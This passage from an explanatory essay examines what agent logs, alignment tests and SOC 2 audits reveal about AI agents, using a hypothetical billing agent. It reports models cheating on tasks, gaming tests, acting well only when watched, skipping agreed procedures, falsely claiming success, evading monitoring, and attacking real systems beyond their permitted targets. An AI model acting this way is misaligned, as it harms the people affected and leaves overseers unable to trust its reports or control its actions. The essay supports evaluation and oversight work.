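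Ghosh's software recorded every tool call in all five conditions, including the one with no added sentence. The model was therefore being logged when it cheated on 22 tasks. As at the hospital, logging alone didn't stop the misconduct, but a short message greatly reduced it.

It isn't clear that the message worked by deterrence. A plain rule that didn't mention any observer had the largest effect. In another experiment, Ghosh told the model that the session was recorded but also gave it a second tool for running commands, falsely described as unrecorded. If the model had been avoiding detection, we would expect it to cheat more, sometimes through that tool. Instead it cheated on 4 of 60 tasks and never used the second tool to write the cheat. In parallel runs, it cheated on 6 tasks with the ordinary recording notice and on 24 with no notice. The experiment was large enough to rule out a return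 to the original level of cheating, but it had only a 41% chance of detecting a shift half that size.

The notice may have reminded the model what its users would object to, or it may have made the model expect to get caught. Ghosh's data can't separate these explanations. Some models also act differently when they suspect a test, and the records didn't include the model's reasoning, which might have revealed such a suspicion.

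The result is also narrow. Ghosh tested most of the sentences on only one model, using small programming tasks with one common way to cheat. A cheaper model, Haiku 5.5, cheated on only two of the 60 tasks to begin with, so there was little cheating for the notice about an AI reviewer to reduce. Ghosh's company makes the logging tool used in the experiment. Ghosh warns that such notices may stop working if training pushes against them or models learn to discount them.

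The retailer can add a sentence with almost no effort, but its agent might do better with "Send invoices only to the customer they belong to" than with a reminder about the log. Neither sentence would help if the agent believed Arno was the right recipient.

### How developers turn records into behaviour

Records can change a model more lastingly if its developer uses them for training. In outline:

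1. People or monitoring software go through the records and find a kind of misconduct, such as cheating on broken tests.
2. The developer builds training tasks on which the same thing could happen, and a grader that scores how the model handles them.
3. The model attempts the tasks many times, and training adjusts its weights so that conduct with high scores becomes more common.
4. The developer releases the new version, and customers switch to it.

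The misconduct can be hard to find because users often don't report it. OpenAI has described a way to look for it by using models to analyse how users react in real conversations. A user who repeats a request or corrects an answer may be showing that the model failed, even if she hasn't noticed what went wrong.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI expanded the graders used in the second step. According to its summary, quoted in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, they assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. They also reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In Gans and Holden's terms, this gives the agent credit for stopping, so the alternative to cheating no longer earns zero reward.

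Training can also reinforce bad behaviour while that behaviour is being recorded. When OpenAI reviewed the records kept during a training run that had contributed to the model behind the attack, it found that complex forms of cheating had become more common as the run went on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that training then reinforced this cheating, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July.

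Developers who penalise only the misconduct their monitors catch may teach a model to hide its misconduct, as happened in an experiment described in *CoT Monitoring*. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI therefore leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag something in training. Hochberg recommends repairing the test or task that rewarded the cheating, so that cheating earns no reward even if nobody detects it.

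A company that rents its model from a developer usually can't carry out these steps itself. The furniture retailer can send its log of misdirected invoices to the supplier, which may or may not use it to train the next version. Meanwhile, the retailer has to rely on what it controls, such as the agent's instructions, its tools and the recipient check it had overlooked.

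## What a clean record shows about alignment

Suppose the furniture retailer runs three billing agents, one each for its customers in Ireland, Spain and Norway. In a year, each agent sends 10,000 emails, and every invoice goes to the customer it belongs to. The logs are complete, and a careful reviewer who reads them all finds nothing wrong. But the agents behave well for different reasons:

- The Irish agent shares its users' aims. It checks who owns an invoice before sending it, and it would do so even if nobody asked.
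- The Spanish agent would send an invoice to anyone who requested it, but its mail tool fills in the owner's address automatically and gives the agent no way to choose another.
- The Norwegian agent checks who owns an invoice only when it thinks somebody is watching. It has read that the retailer logs every email.

The logs are identical because checking means comparing two names the agent has already read, which takes no tool call. The agents behave differently only when something changes.

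| Change | Irish agent | Spanish agent | Norwegian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mail tool lets the agent choose the recipient | No difference | Sends invoices to people who don't own them | No difference |
| The agent comes to believe that logging has stopped | No difference | No difference | Stops checking and misdirects some invoices |

A log records an agent's conduct, which is what it did in the situations that arose. Alignment is a disposition, so it depends on what the agent would do across all the situations that might arise.

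A clean log is evidence of alignment only if a misaligned agent would have been less likely to produce it. All three agents would almost certainly have produced this log, so it gives the retailer no reason to favour one explanation over another. The log is strong evidence that the agent isn't careless, because an agent that misaddressed one email in every thousand would almost certainly have made mistakes in 10,000 emails.

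The difference between the agents didn't affect last year's customers, and the retailer can keep the Spanish agent's customers safe by leaving the mail tool unchanged. But the difference matters when the retailer wants to use the clean year to justify something new, such as letting the agent write to suppliers or approve refunds.

### What the inference assumes

Even with a complete log and a reviewer who misses nothing, the step from a clean record to an aligned agent needs three premises:

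1. The record is a representative sample of the situations the agent will face, including ones in which misbehaving is possible and would help it finish a task.
2. The agent doesn't act differently when it suspects that somebody is watching or testing it.
3. The rules that the reviewer applied capture what people wanted from the agent.

The Spanish agent's log isn't representative because it contains no situation where the agent could have chosen a recipient. The Norwegian agent acts differently when watched. The email to Arno Keller shows how the premise about rules can fail. The email complied with the retailer's rule that billing replies need no approval, so a reviewer checking the log against that rule would have passed it.

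### Situations missing from the record

An agent can behave very differently in ordinary and unusual situations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The company later found a fourth incident. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

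In the incident that worried Anthropic most, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, and published an alignment assessment in September 2026. The search found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe. That is about one run in 69 million. Someone who read a million of these transcripts at random would have had about a 1.5% chance of finding any of the seven.

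Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The program that ran the exercise tried to provoke misconduct, which probably raised the figure, and the 481 million transcripts covered many other tasks and models. Even so, the contrast shows that the rate of misconduct depends on the situations a model faces as well as on the model itself. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use.

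Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a security exercise with no permitted solution and a mix of signs of simulation and signs of reality. Anthropic has since added one, and thinks other gaps probably remain.

Testers who report clean results sometimes state this limit themselves. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They confirmed no cases of sabotage. Writing about tests of newer models, UK AISI warned that good results can't show that a model will never undermine safety work. It had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and the models might have behaved differently because they recognised that they were being tested.

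### Rules that leave out what people wanted

None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents listed which systems the models could attack. A reviewer who compared the transcripts with the instructions line by line would therefore have had no such list to check for violations, although nobody at Anthropic wanted the models to attack strangers.

Milder cases occur in training. Anthropic looked for episodes in which Mythos 5 recognised a constraint, rationalised ignoring it and then violated it. A classifier flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of episodes, depending on the stage of training. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. A record containing only the grade would have looked clean in one of these episodes, where the model reasoned that force-quitting a program was technically a violation but that the grading covered only the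 final state of a file.

### Newer models that attack less and suspect tests more

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*. Agents it was testing on hacking exercises had acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

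UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Simon Willison, a software developer, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. He has a point if the question is how often such attacks would happen in products that keep the filters on. But a tester would also remove outside limits to tell the Spanish agent from the Irish one, so the permissive conditions make the test more informative about disposition.

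*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other models would do the same. The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, repeating the exercises several times for most models. Each exercise named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They also read the models' written reasoning to learn why the models stopped when they did.

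| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
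| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models have perfect scores, but they gave different reasons for not attacking. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it couldn't see how to make an attack work, much as the Spanish agent is harmless because of its mail tool. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such models might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Both an aligned model and a model that suspected its alignment was being tested would write this.

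Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, all released later, suspected this much more often and attacked in 1% of runs or fewer. They may have attacked less because their alignment had improved, because they recognised the test, or both.

A little algebra shows how much the explanation matters. Let *a* be the share of runs in which a model suspects an alignment test, *v* its attack rate in those runs, and *u* its attack rate in the others. The measured rate is

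*av* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

For predicting what a model will do at work, where it usually has no such suspicion, *u* is the better guide. If Mythos 5 suspected a test in only 2% of runs, its *u* must be close to the measured 60%, whatever it did in the rest. For a model with a measured rate of 1%, the possible range is much wider. The following values of *a* are invented:

| Share of runs in which the model suspects a test | Highest possible attack rate in the other runs |
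|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 98% | 50% |

Setting aside the runs in which a model wrote down its suspicion isn't enough, because it may have suspicions that it doesn't write down. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers included a test of alignment. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so it is unclear in how many runs the model suspected this while it worked.

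A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may see no harm in an attack, so a simulated test can also overstate what it would do to real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% rate is therefore hard to compare with the rates of models that said so less often, although the attacks were still outside the task.

In Anthropic's own simulated exercise, Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 1% and 0.3% in the UK tests. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 did worse than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in both sets of tests, so that comparison is much better supported than any individual rate.

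### What misconduct in a record shows

Records that contain misconduct support firmer conclusions than clean ones. They disprove a claim of perfect compliance, and they can help people estimate how common a behaviour is and whether it is becoming more or less common.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, examined 8,600 sessions in which coding agents worked for real users. It looked for two behaviours, evading monitoring and misrepresenting success, and found severe cases of each in around 2% of sessions, or about 170. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that reviewing agents had approved their work. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. A list of their tool calls would show that they disabled the tests, but not that they had first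 recognised a reason not to.

Because these were real jobs, the agents had less reason to suspect a test. But the sample has its own bias, since some sessions came from Transluce's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection from open-source developers. People who work in public may give their agents different tasks than a bank or a furniture retailer would, and watch them differently. The 2% also depends on how accurately Transluce's judges sorted the sessions, because even a few false alarms can distort the rate when misconduct is rare. Repeating the study on the same kind of sessions would be a more reliable way to measure a trend than using this one figure to estimate the rate elsewhere.

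### When an agent agrees to a procedure and skips it

What a record can show also depends on which part of the agent's work it covers. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to read 50 files one at a time, while also giving them a tool that read many files at once. No model followed the procedure in any of the 60 sessions with the default wording, although they had agreed to it at least 90% of the time. Shin defines the compliance gap as the rate at which a model agrees to a procedure minus the rate at which it follows it. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in ten sessions out of ten and complied in none, so its gap was 100 percentage points.

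The output gave readers little sign of the problem. Nine people read only the models' text from 29 pairs of sessions. In 15 cases the model had followed its instructions, and the majority of readers identified none of them. Automatically scoring the tool-call logs gave the right answer at least 95% of the time.

Shin also gives a mathematical reason why reading the text isn't enough. If *y* is the text a model produces and *b* is its tool calls, someone who reads only *y* can at best work out E[*b* | *y*], the behaviour to expect given that text. No reader, human or AI, can recover the remaining difference, *b* − E[*b* | *y*], from the text, because two sessions can contain the same text and different tool calls. The argument doesn't show that this difference is always large. AI judges that read the same sessions were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing,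 so the text did contain some clues.

The gap varied greatly with the task. When Shin asked the models to find and mask personal information before analysing the data, they followed the procedure in 4% of sessions. This task offered no tool for reading files in bulk, so that shortcut can't explain the result. When he asked them to record a reason for each decision, they did so in 97% of sessions. These models were far more reliable at producing audit evidence than at carrying out a privacy safeguard.

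The 0% does not establish a fixed disposition. Shin's default wording was "check these files", and adding "do NOT batch read" raised compliance to 90–100% in four of the six models. A single correction during the session worked in all 30 cases. Much of the gap may come from how firmly a user states the procedure, and newer models may behave differently.

At the retailer, a skipped procedure could stay hidden for a long time. Suppose an employee tells an agent to open all 50 of a customer's invoices before summarizing what the customer owes. The agent opens ten and guesses the rest from the customer's usual orders. The summary will often be right, so a reviewer who looks only at summaries and complaints will find a clean record until a customer orders something unusual, even though the log would list only ten opened files.

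### Telling a mistake from disregard for harm

A transcript can sometimes show why an agent did something wrong, particularly if its developer can replay it. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the incidents, changed the information they were given, and tested whether they still took the harmful action.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in the systems of a fictional company. It came across a real company with almost the same name, downloaded its users' records and deleted an account. These are the results of restarting it near the attack:

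| Information added | Runs in which it acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real, and evidence of this made almost no difference, but evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference. The model seems to have wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part, and it was careless about checking.

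With Mythos 5, by contrast, stronger evidence that the internet was real, given just before the model committed to publishing its package on PyPI, raised the share of runs in which it said the internet was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it continued to act outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs, with or without the stronger evidence. Only a plain statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

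An inability to recognise the evidence doesn't explain this. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each tool call on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of them.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions. They replayed the UK incident and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. With more of these statements, the model more often answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 statements. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of another 25 runs. An auditor who interviewed this model about its intentions would have formed a much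 better opinion of it than its conduct justified.

Anthropic changed its account because of these replays. In July, it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. By September, it attributed them to biased reasoning and recklessness, and regretted making strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Written reasoning is useful evidence of a model's motives but not a reliable record of them, because models don't write down everything that influences them and may justify a choice they have already made.

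Such reasoning can make a record look clean. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led the system to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

The retailer could replay the Keller email in the same way, using a copy of the agent with no connection to the mail server. It would restart the copy just before the email, add a note that the invoices don't belong to Arno, and repeat the run perhaps 50 times. If the copy no longer tries to send the email, the agent had probably confused two customers. If it still tries, the retailer has a more serious problem than a confusing search result. Replays have limits too, because the copy inherits everything the agent had already done and may continue partly because of it.

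### Whether the record understates the risk

In October 2026, METR set out an approach to risk assessment in which assessors first survey the known record of misbehaviour and then consider whether it understates the risk. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, one such survey, lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and scores each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception. Twenty-five involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence.

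That last result might mean that agents didn't do such things, or that such incidents rarely reach the list because an agent that erases the evidence leaves little to report. We can't tell which from the survey alone. OpenAI has since reported agents that weakened the monitoring meant to cover them.

An undercount can have more ordinary causes. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some in which a model had internet access. One of these contained an incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August while collecting transcripts for METR. A record of past models can also understate what more capable ones will do. In the UK tests, the attack rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that more capable models may face fewer practical obstacles.

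Outsiders need non-public information to judge how much the public record omits. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

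Even with access, auditors need a way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to do this. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

### How varied observation raises confidence

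A defender of clean records can reply that people also judge one another by conduct. Nobody can inspect a colleague's disposition, but twenty years of honest dealing, in good times and bad, is a sound reason to trust her. The same reasoning applies to AI agents if their situations vary in ways that would expose the other explanations for a clean record.

The retailer can test whether its agent resembles the Spanish one by giving a disconnected copy of the agent a mail tool that accepts any address. To test whether it resembles the Norwegian one, the retailer needs situations in which the agent has reason to think nobody is recording it, as Ghosh created with a tool falsely described as unrecorded. Another 10,000 ordinary emails would not help the retailer detect either kind of agent.

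Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent recognises nine tests out of ten and misbehaves on the rest. It has about a 12% chance of getting through 20 tests without misbehaving, and about a 0.5% chance of getting through 50. A long clean record across such tests would be strong evidence against this explanation.

The calculation assumes that recognising one test does not help the agent recognise the next. If all 50 share some giveaway, such as the way a simulator writes its messages, an agent that has learned to spot it will pass them all. The tests by Anthropic and UK AISI both used versions of the same auditing software, Petri, so clean results on both are weaker evidence than they would be if the tests had nothing in common.

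Real work gives a model fewer reasons to suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs that its models thought they were in a simulation in only 0.76% of internal traffic. But real work rarely produces the unusual situations in which models have behaved worst, so a good record there doesn't show what the agent would do in them. The retailer can combine some of the benefits of tests and real work by giving the fictitious customers from its response drill similar names and adding a request from one of them to the ordinary queue, where nothing marks it as a test.

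## What a SOC 2 report asserts

Suppose the furniture retailer tells Anna Keller that it holds a SOC 2 report, and she concludes that its safeguards protect her invoices. Her conclusion follows only if the auditor worked from honest evidence and the report covers safeguards that apply to the agent's emails. Those safeguards must also have worked on the occasions the auditor didn't test, and must still work now. Anyone with a copy of the report can check part of this, because auditors have to write down what they examined and assumed.

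### Who wrote what in METR's report

The Type 1 report on METR's evaluation platform is 40 pages long, and three of those pages are the opinion of the auditor, Insight Assurance. METR is responsible for most of the remaining content, and for identifying the risks and specifying the measures that address them.

METR also chose much of what the auditor would judge. It selected the security category and left out the other four. It defined the system as the programs that run its tests, the stored results and the website where staff view them, and excluded developers' sandboxes and accounts outside production. It set its own security commitments, such as limiting access to what people need for their role, scanning for vulnerabilities and encrypting customer data.

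The AICPA's criteria limit this freedom, because a company that chooses the security category has to meet all the criteria that apply to its system. But each criterion comes with "points of focus", which only suggest what a company might consider. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls don't have to address every point. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion, so two companies can meet the same one with quite different measures. One measure can also serve several criteria, as METR's annual risk assessment does for six, so the length of a company's list of measures by criterion is a poor guide to how much it does.

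Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts the platform, and METR leaves the physical security of the data centres and the destruction of old hardware to AWS. METR reads AWS's own SOC 2 report once a year, but Insight Assurance didn't examine AWS's measures. Anyone who uses METR's report to judge whether stored data is safe therefore also relies on AWS's report, which comes from a different auditor.

### What the opinion promises

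Insight Assurance concluded that METR's controls were "suitably designed as of August 1, 2025, to provide reasonable assurance" that METR would meet its commitments. This conclusion depended on the controls operating effectively on that date and on AWS fulfilling its responsibilities.

"Suitably designed" means a measure would do its job if people carried it out. METR says that every quarter it reviews who has access to its systems. The auditor judged that such a review, together with the other measures, would keep access restricted. The auditor also found that METR's description fairly presented a system that METR had designed and put in place. But the auditor gave no opinion on whether the reviews worked, which is the first of the two conditions.

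"Reasonable assurance" is less than a guarantee. The auditor says the limits of any system of controls include human error and the possibility that somebody circumvents the controls. It also warns readers against projecting its conclusions into the future, since conditions change and people may stop following procedures. In the four and a half months between the examination date and the auditor's signature, METR switched its main internal service from one program, Vivaria, to another, Inspect Action.

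The opinion covers METR's safeguards, not the conduct of any AI model. If every agent that METR tested on the platform had cheated, the auditor could still have signed the same opinion, because cheating on a test doesn't show that METR's access rules or encryption were badly designed.

The same applies to commercial agents. Salesforce's *SOC 3 Report* (2026), a shorter public version of a SOC 2 report, covers the company's agent platform, Agentforce, from September 2025 to January 2026. It deals with the security, availability and confidentiality of customer data but leaves out processing integrity, which is whether a system's processing is complete, accurate and authorised. That category is the closest to what went wrong with Anna's invoices. Google Cloud's *SOC 2* lists several agent products among the services that its Type 2 reports cover. A buyer who sees an agent on such a list learns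 that an auditor examined safeguards around the product, but could easily assume that the auditor also examined the agent's decisions.

### How a Type 2 auditor tests a measure

A Type 2 report replaces the first of the two conditions with a finding. For example, the software company OneMeta has published one covering August to October 2024, which adds the auditor's tests to the list of controls. When people carry out a measure many times, auditors usually test a sample of those instances.

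Suppose the retailer requires an employee to approve every refund its agent proposes, and the agent proposes 6,000 a year. The auditor picks 25 at random and finds an approval for each. The auditor then has to consider sampling risk. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, which regulates US public-company audits, describes this as the possibility that a sample leads to a different conclusion than testing every item would.

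If a share *p* of all refunds lack approval, the chance that one randomly chosen refund has it is 1 − *p*. For *n* independent samples, the chance that all of them have it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor decides how large a risk, α, of being misled by a clean sample is acceptable, commonly 10% or 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to α and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate consistent with a clean sample:

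*p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

The confidence level is 1 − α, so α is 0.10 for 90% confidence.

| Samples, all clean | Highest failure rate at 90% confidence | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| 45 | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| 60 | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0.8% | 1.0% |

McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reproduces a similar table from the AICPA's sampling guide. Its figures for samples of 25, 45, 60 and 300 agree with these to within a tenth of a percentage point.

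At 90% confidence, as many as 528 of the retailer's 6,000 refunds could have lacked approval. The true number may well be zero, but 25 clean samples aren't enough to show that.

### Sample sizes in practice

These sample sizes are typical. Linford & Company, an accounting firm that performs SOC 2 examinations, starts with 25 items when a population has at least 250, and aligns its sample sizes with the AICPA's guide. For a monthly check, it tests three months of the year. If the retailer had skipped such a check in three months of the year, a random sample of three months would include none of the skipped months 38% of the time.

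Financial auditors use similar numbers. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large accounting firms about their tests of controls. The firms typically planned for no failures in the sample and tolerated a failure rate of 5% to 10% in the population, which implies samples of 22 to 59 items. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) sets 45 items for a tolerable rate of 5% at 90% confidence. It sets 58 items at 95% confidence for testing compliance with the law where an agency's controls are ineffective.

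Auditors disagree about what to do when a sample contains a failure. Linford & Company expands the sample from 25 to 40 after one failure and to 60 after a second, and fails the measure after a third. GAO tells its auditors not to expand a sample and then judge it by the usual tables, because the extra chances make passing easier. A measure that fails 10% of the time has about a 7% chance of passing on a sample of 25 that can't be expanded, and about a 12% chance under Linford & Company's procedure. This modest increase pushes the risk of a wrong pass above the 10% allowed at 90% confidence.

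How auditors choose the items can matter more. The formula assumes random selection, but five of the six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed also allowed "haphazard" selection, in which auditors try to avoid bias but don't use a random method. GAO notes that nobody can calculate a confidence level for such a sample.

The list the auditor samples from also has to be complete. If the auditor selects refunds from the agent's log, a refund missing from the log can't be selected. Under GAO's manual, financial auditors handle the equivalent problem by starting from an independent source, such as a shipping log, and checking whether each item also appears in the accounts. At the retailer, the auditor could start from the bank's list of refunds.

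When the auditor can't find evidence for a sampled item and can't test it another way, GAO requires the auditor to count it as a failure. The supplier payment for invoice 7731, whose log entry had no approval field, would count as a failure even if a manager had approved it in conversation. This rule stops companies from passing by losing their records. But a manager who clicks "approve" without looking still passes, even though one who considers each payment carefully and records nothing fails.

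Customers often see a clean result without details of the tests behind it. Goodfire, an AI company, announced in *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* that its audit had found "no exceptions". This means the auditor reported no failures in the tests, but readers need the full report to learn what the tests were. Even the full report may not give the sample size. A 1995 interpretation on the PCAOB's website, written for an earlier kind of report on service providers, required auditors to give the sample size if they found relevant exceptions, but otherwise let them write "No relevant exceptions noted".

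### What sampling can show about an agent's errors

A tolerable failure rate of 5% suits the purpose auditors developed it for, even though it sounds lax. GAO's example of a failure is an invoice that no authorised person has approved and initialled. Most such invoices are probably correct anyway, and financial auditors also check the amounts directly. GAO cites the additional evidence from those checks as a reason for settling for 90% confidence in its tests of controls.

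When an agent acts without approval, a failure can be the harm itself. At 20,000 emails a day, an agent that misdirects one in 100,000 sends an invoice to the wrong customer every five days. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than this, the retailer would need *n* clean emails, where

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 300,000.

An AI agent that sends 20,000 emails a day would send 300,000 in 15 days, but an employee who spent 20 seconds on each would need about 1,670 hours to check them. If none of 25 sampled emails were misdirected, the error rate could still be as high as 8.8% at 90% confidence, or 1,760 misdirected emails a day.

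The 300,000 emails must also be independent, but an agent's mistakes are often correlated. Suppose the agent makes a mistake only when a search returns two customers with similar names, which happens in one request in a thousand. A random sample of 25 requests has a 97.5% chance of containing no such case. A large random sample would include some, but 300,000 emails from a month in which no one named Keller asked for invoices would be weak evidence about the next month.

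Model updates also limit how many emails can be sampled from each version. GAO has auditors draw separate samples from separate offices if the offices don't share one overall system of controls. By the same reasoning, emails sent by last month's model aren't a sample of what this month's model does. If an agent sends 200 emails a day and its supplier changes the model every 30 days, the retailer collects only 6,000 emails per version. If none contains an error, the retailer can rule out error rates above about one in 2,000 at 95% confidence.

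For simple rules, the retailer can avoid sampling. If its log recorded the owner of each invoice as well as the recipient of each email, a program could compare the two for every message in the year. Auditors would then need to test the program and check that the log is complete.

Christensen and colleagues found that auditors sample automated measures less often than manual ones. Code that compares two customer numbers will give the same result every time, so one well-chosen test can be enough if nobody has changed or disabled the code since. Relying on one test would be a mistake with a language model that reviews each email, because it may give a different answer for the same email.

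KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) warns buyers about a related error, which it calls the "test of one" fallacy. An auditor who inspects a single security alert has shown that the company has a tool that produces alerts, but not that anyone dealt with the alerts over the following months.

### The criteria applied to an agent

The security criteria in METR's report include groups on access, monitoring and change management. An auditor could apply all three to the retailer's billing agent, but none mentions AI agents, so the auditor would have to decide what each requires of the agent.

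| Criteria | What an auditor might request | What a pass would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Access (CC6) | A list of the agent's credentials and permissions, who approved them, and records of regular access reviews | Whether the agent uses its permitted access correctly |
| Monitoring (CC7) | The logs, the rules that trigger alerts, and tickets showing who investigated each alert and when | Whether any rule recognises the agent's mistakes, and whether people respond before the harm is done |
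| Change management (CC8) | A list of changes to the agent's instructions, tools and model, with the tests and approval for each | Whether the tests included the situation that later went wrong |

The Keller email could have passed under all three headings. A billing agent needs to open customers' records and send email, so an access review would have confirmed both permissions. An auditor who found the agent using an administrator's account would have reported a real problem, but not the one that exposed Anna's invoices.

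METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes monitoring that many companies lack. METR sends logs from most of its platforms to one system, which checks them for signs of problems such as a stolen account or unauthorised access to data, and automatically escalates any alert that remains unresolved for 12 hours. At the retailer, this system would catch an intruder who had taken over the agent's account, but the email to Arno would probably have triggered no alert, because the agent used its own account, opened a record it was allowed to open, and got the result "success". Escalation after 12 hours would also come far too late for a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

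Change management controls depend on what counts as a change. METR requires people to authorise, test and approve changes to its software, and no one may approve their own change. Suppose the retailer follows the same rule for its program code but lets the marketing manager edit the agent's instructions on a settings page. An auditor who samples changes from the code repository will never select one of those edits, although one sentence in the instructions can alter what the agent does for every customer. The retailer may also have no record of changes its supplier makes to the model.

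Some safeguards may never operate during the audit period. If the retailer has a switch that stops the agent but nobody used it all year, the auditor has no use of it to examine. According to a summary by Schellman, another audit firm, the AICPA's revised guide explains how auditors should assess and report controls that didn't operate during the period. Such a note is worth looking for, because the stop switch may be the most important safeguard when something goes seriously wrong.

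Auditors are also supposed to adapt their tests to the company. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, examinations that use identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests whatever the client's circumstances don't conform to professional standards. Under that rule, it would be hard to justify testing the retailer exactly as before once an agent had taken over its refunds. Customers may also press for more detail. A line such as "annual penetration testing is performed with findings remediated" may no longer satisfy them, according to EY's *How AI vulnerability discovery is rapidly reshaping SOC reporting*, since AI now finds and combines weaknesses in minutes or hours.

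### The defence of SOC 2 reports

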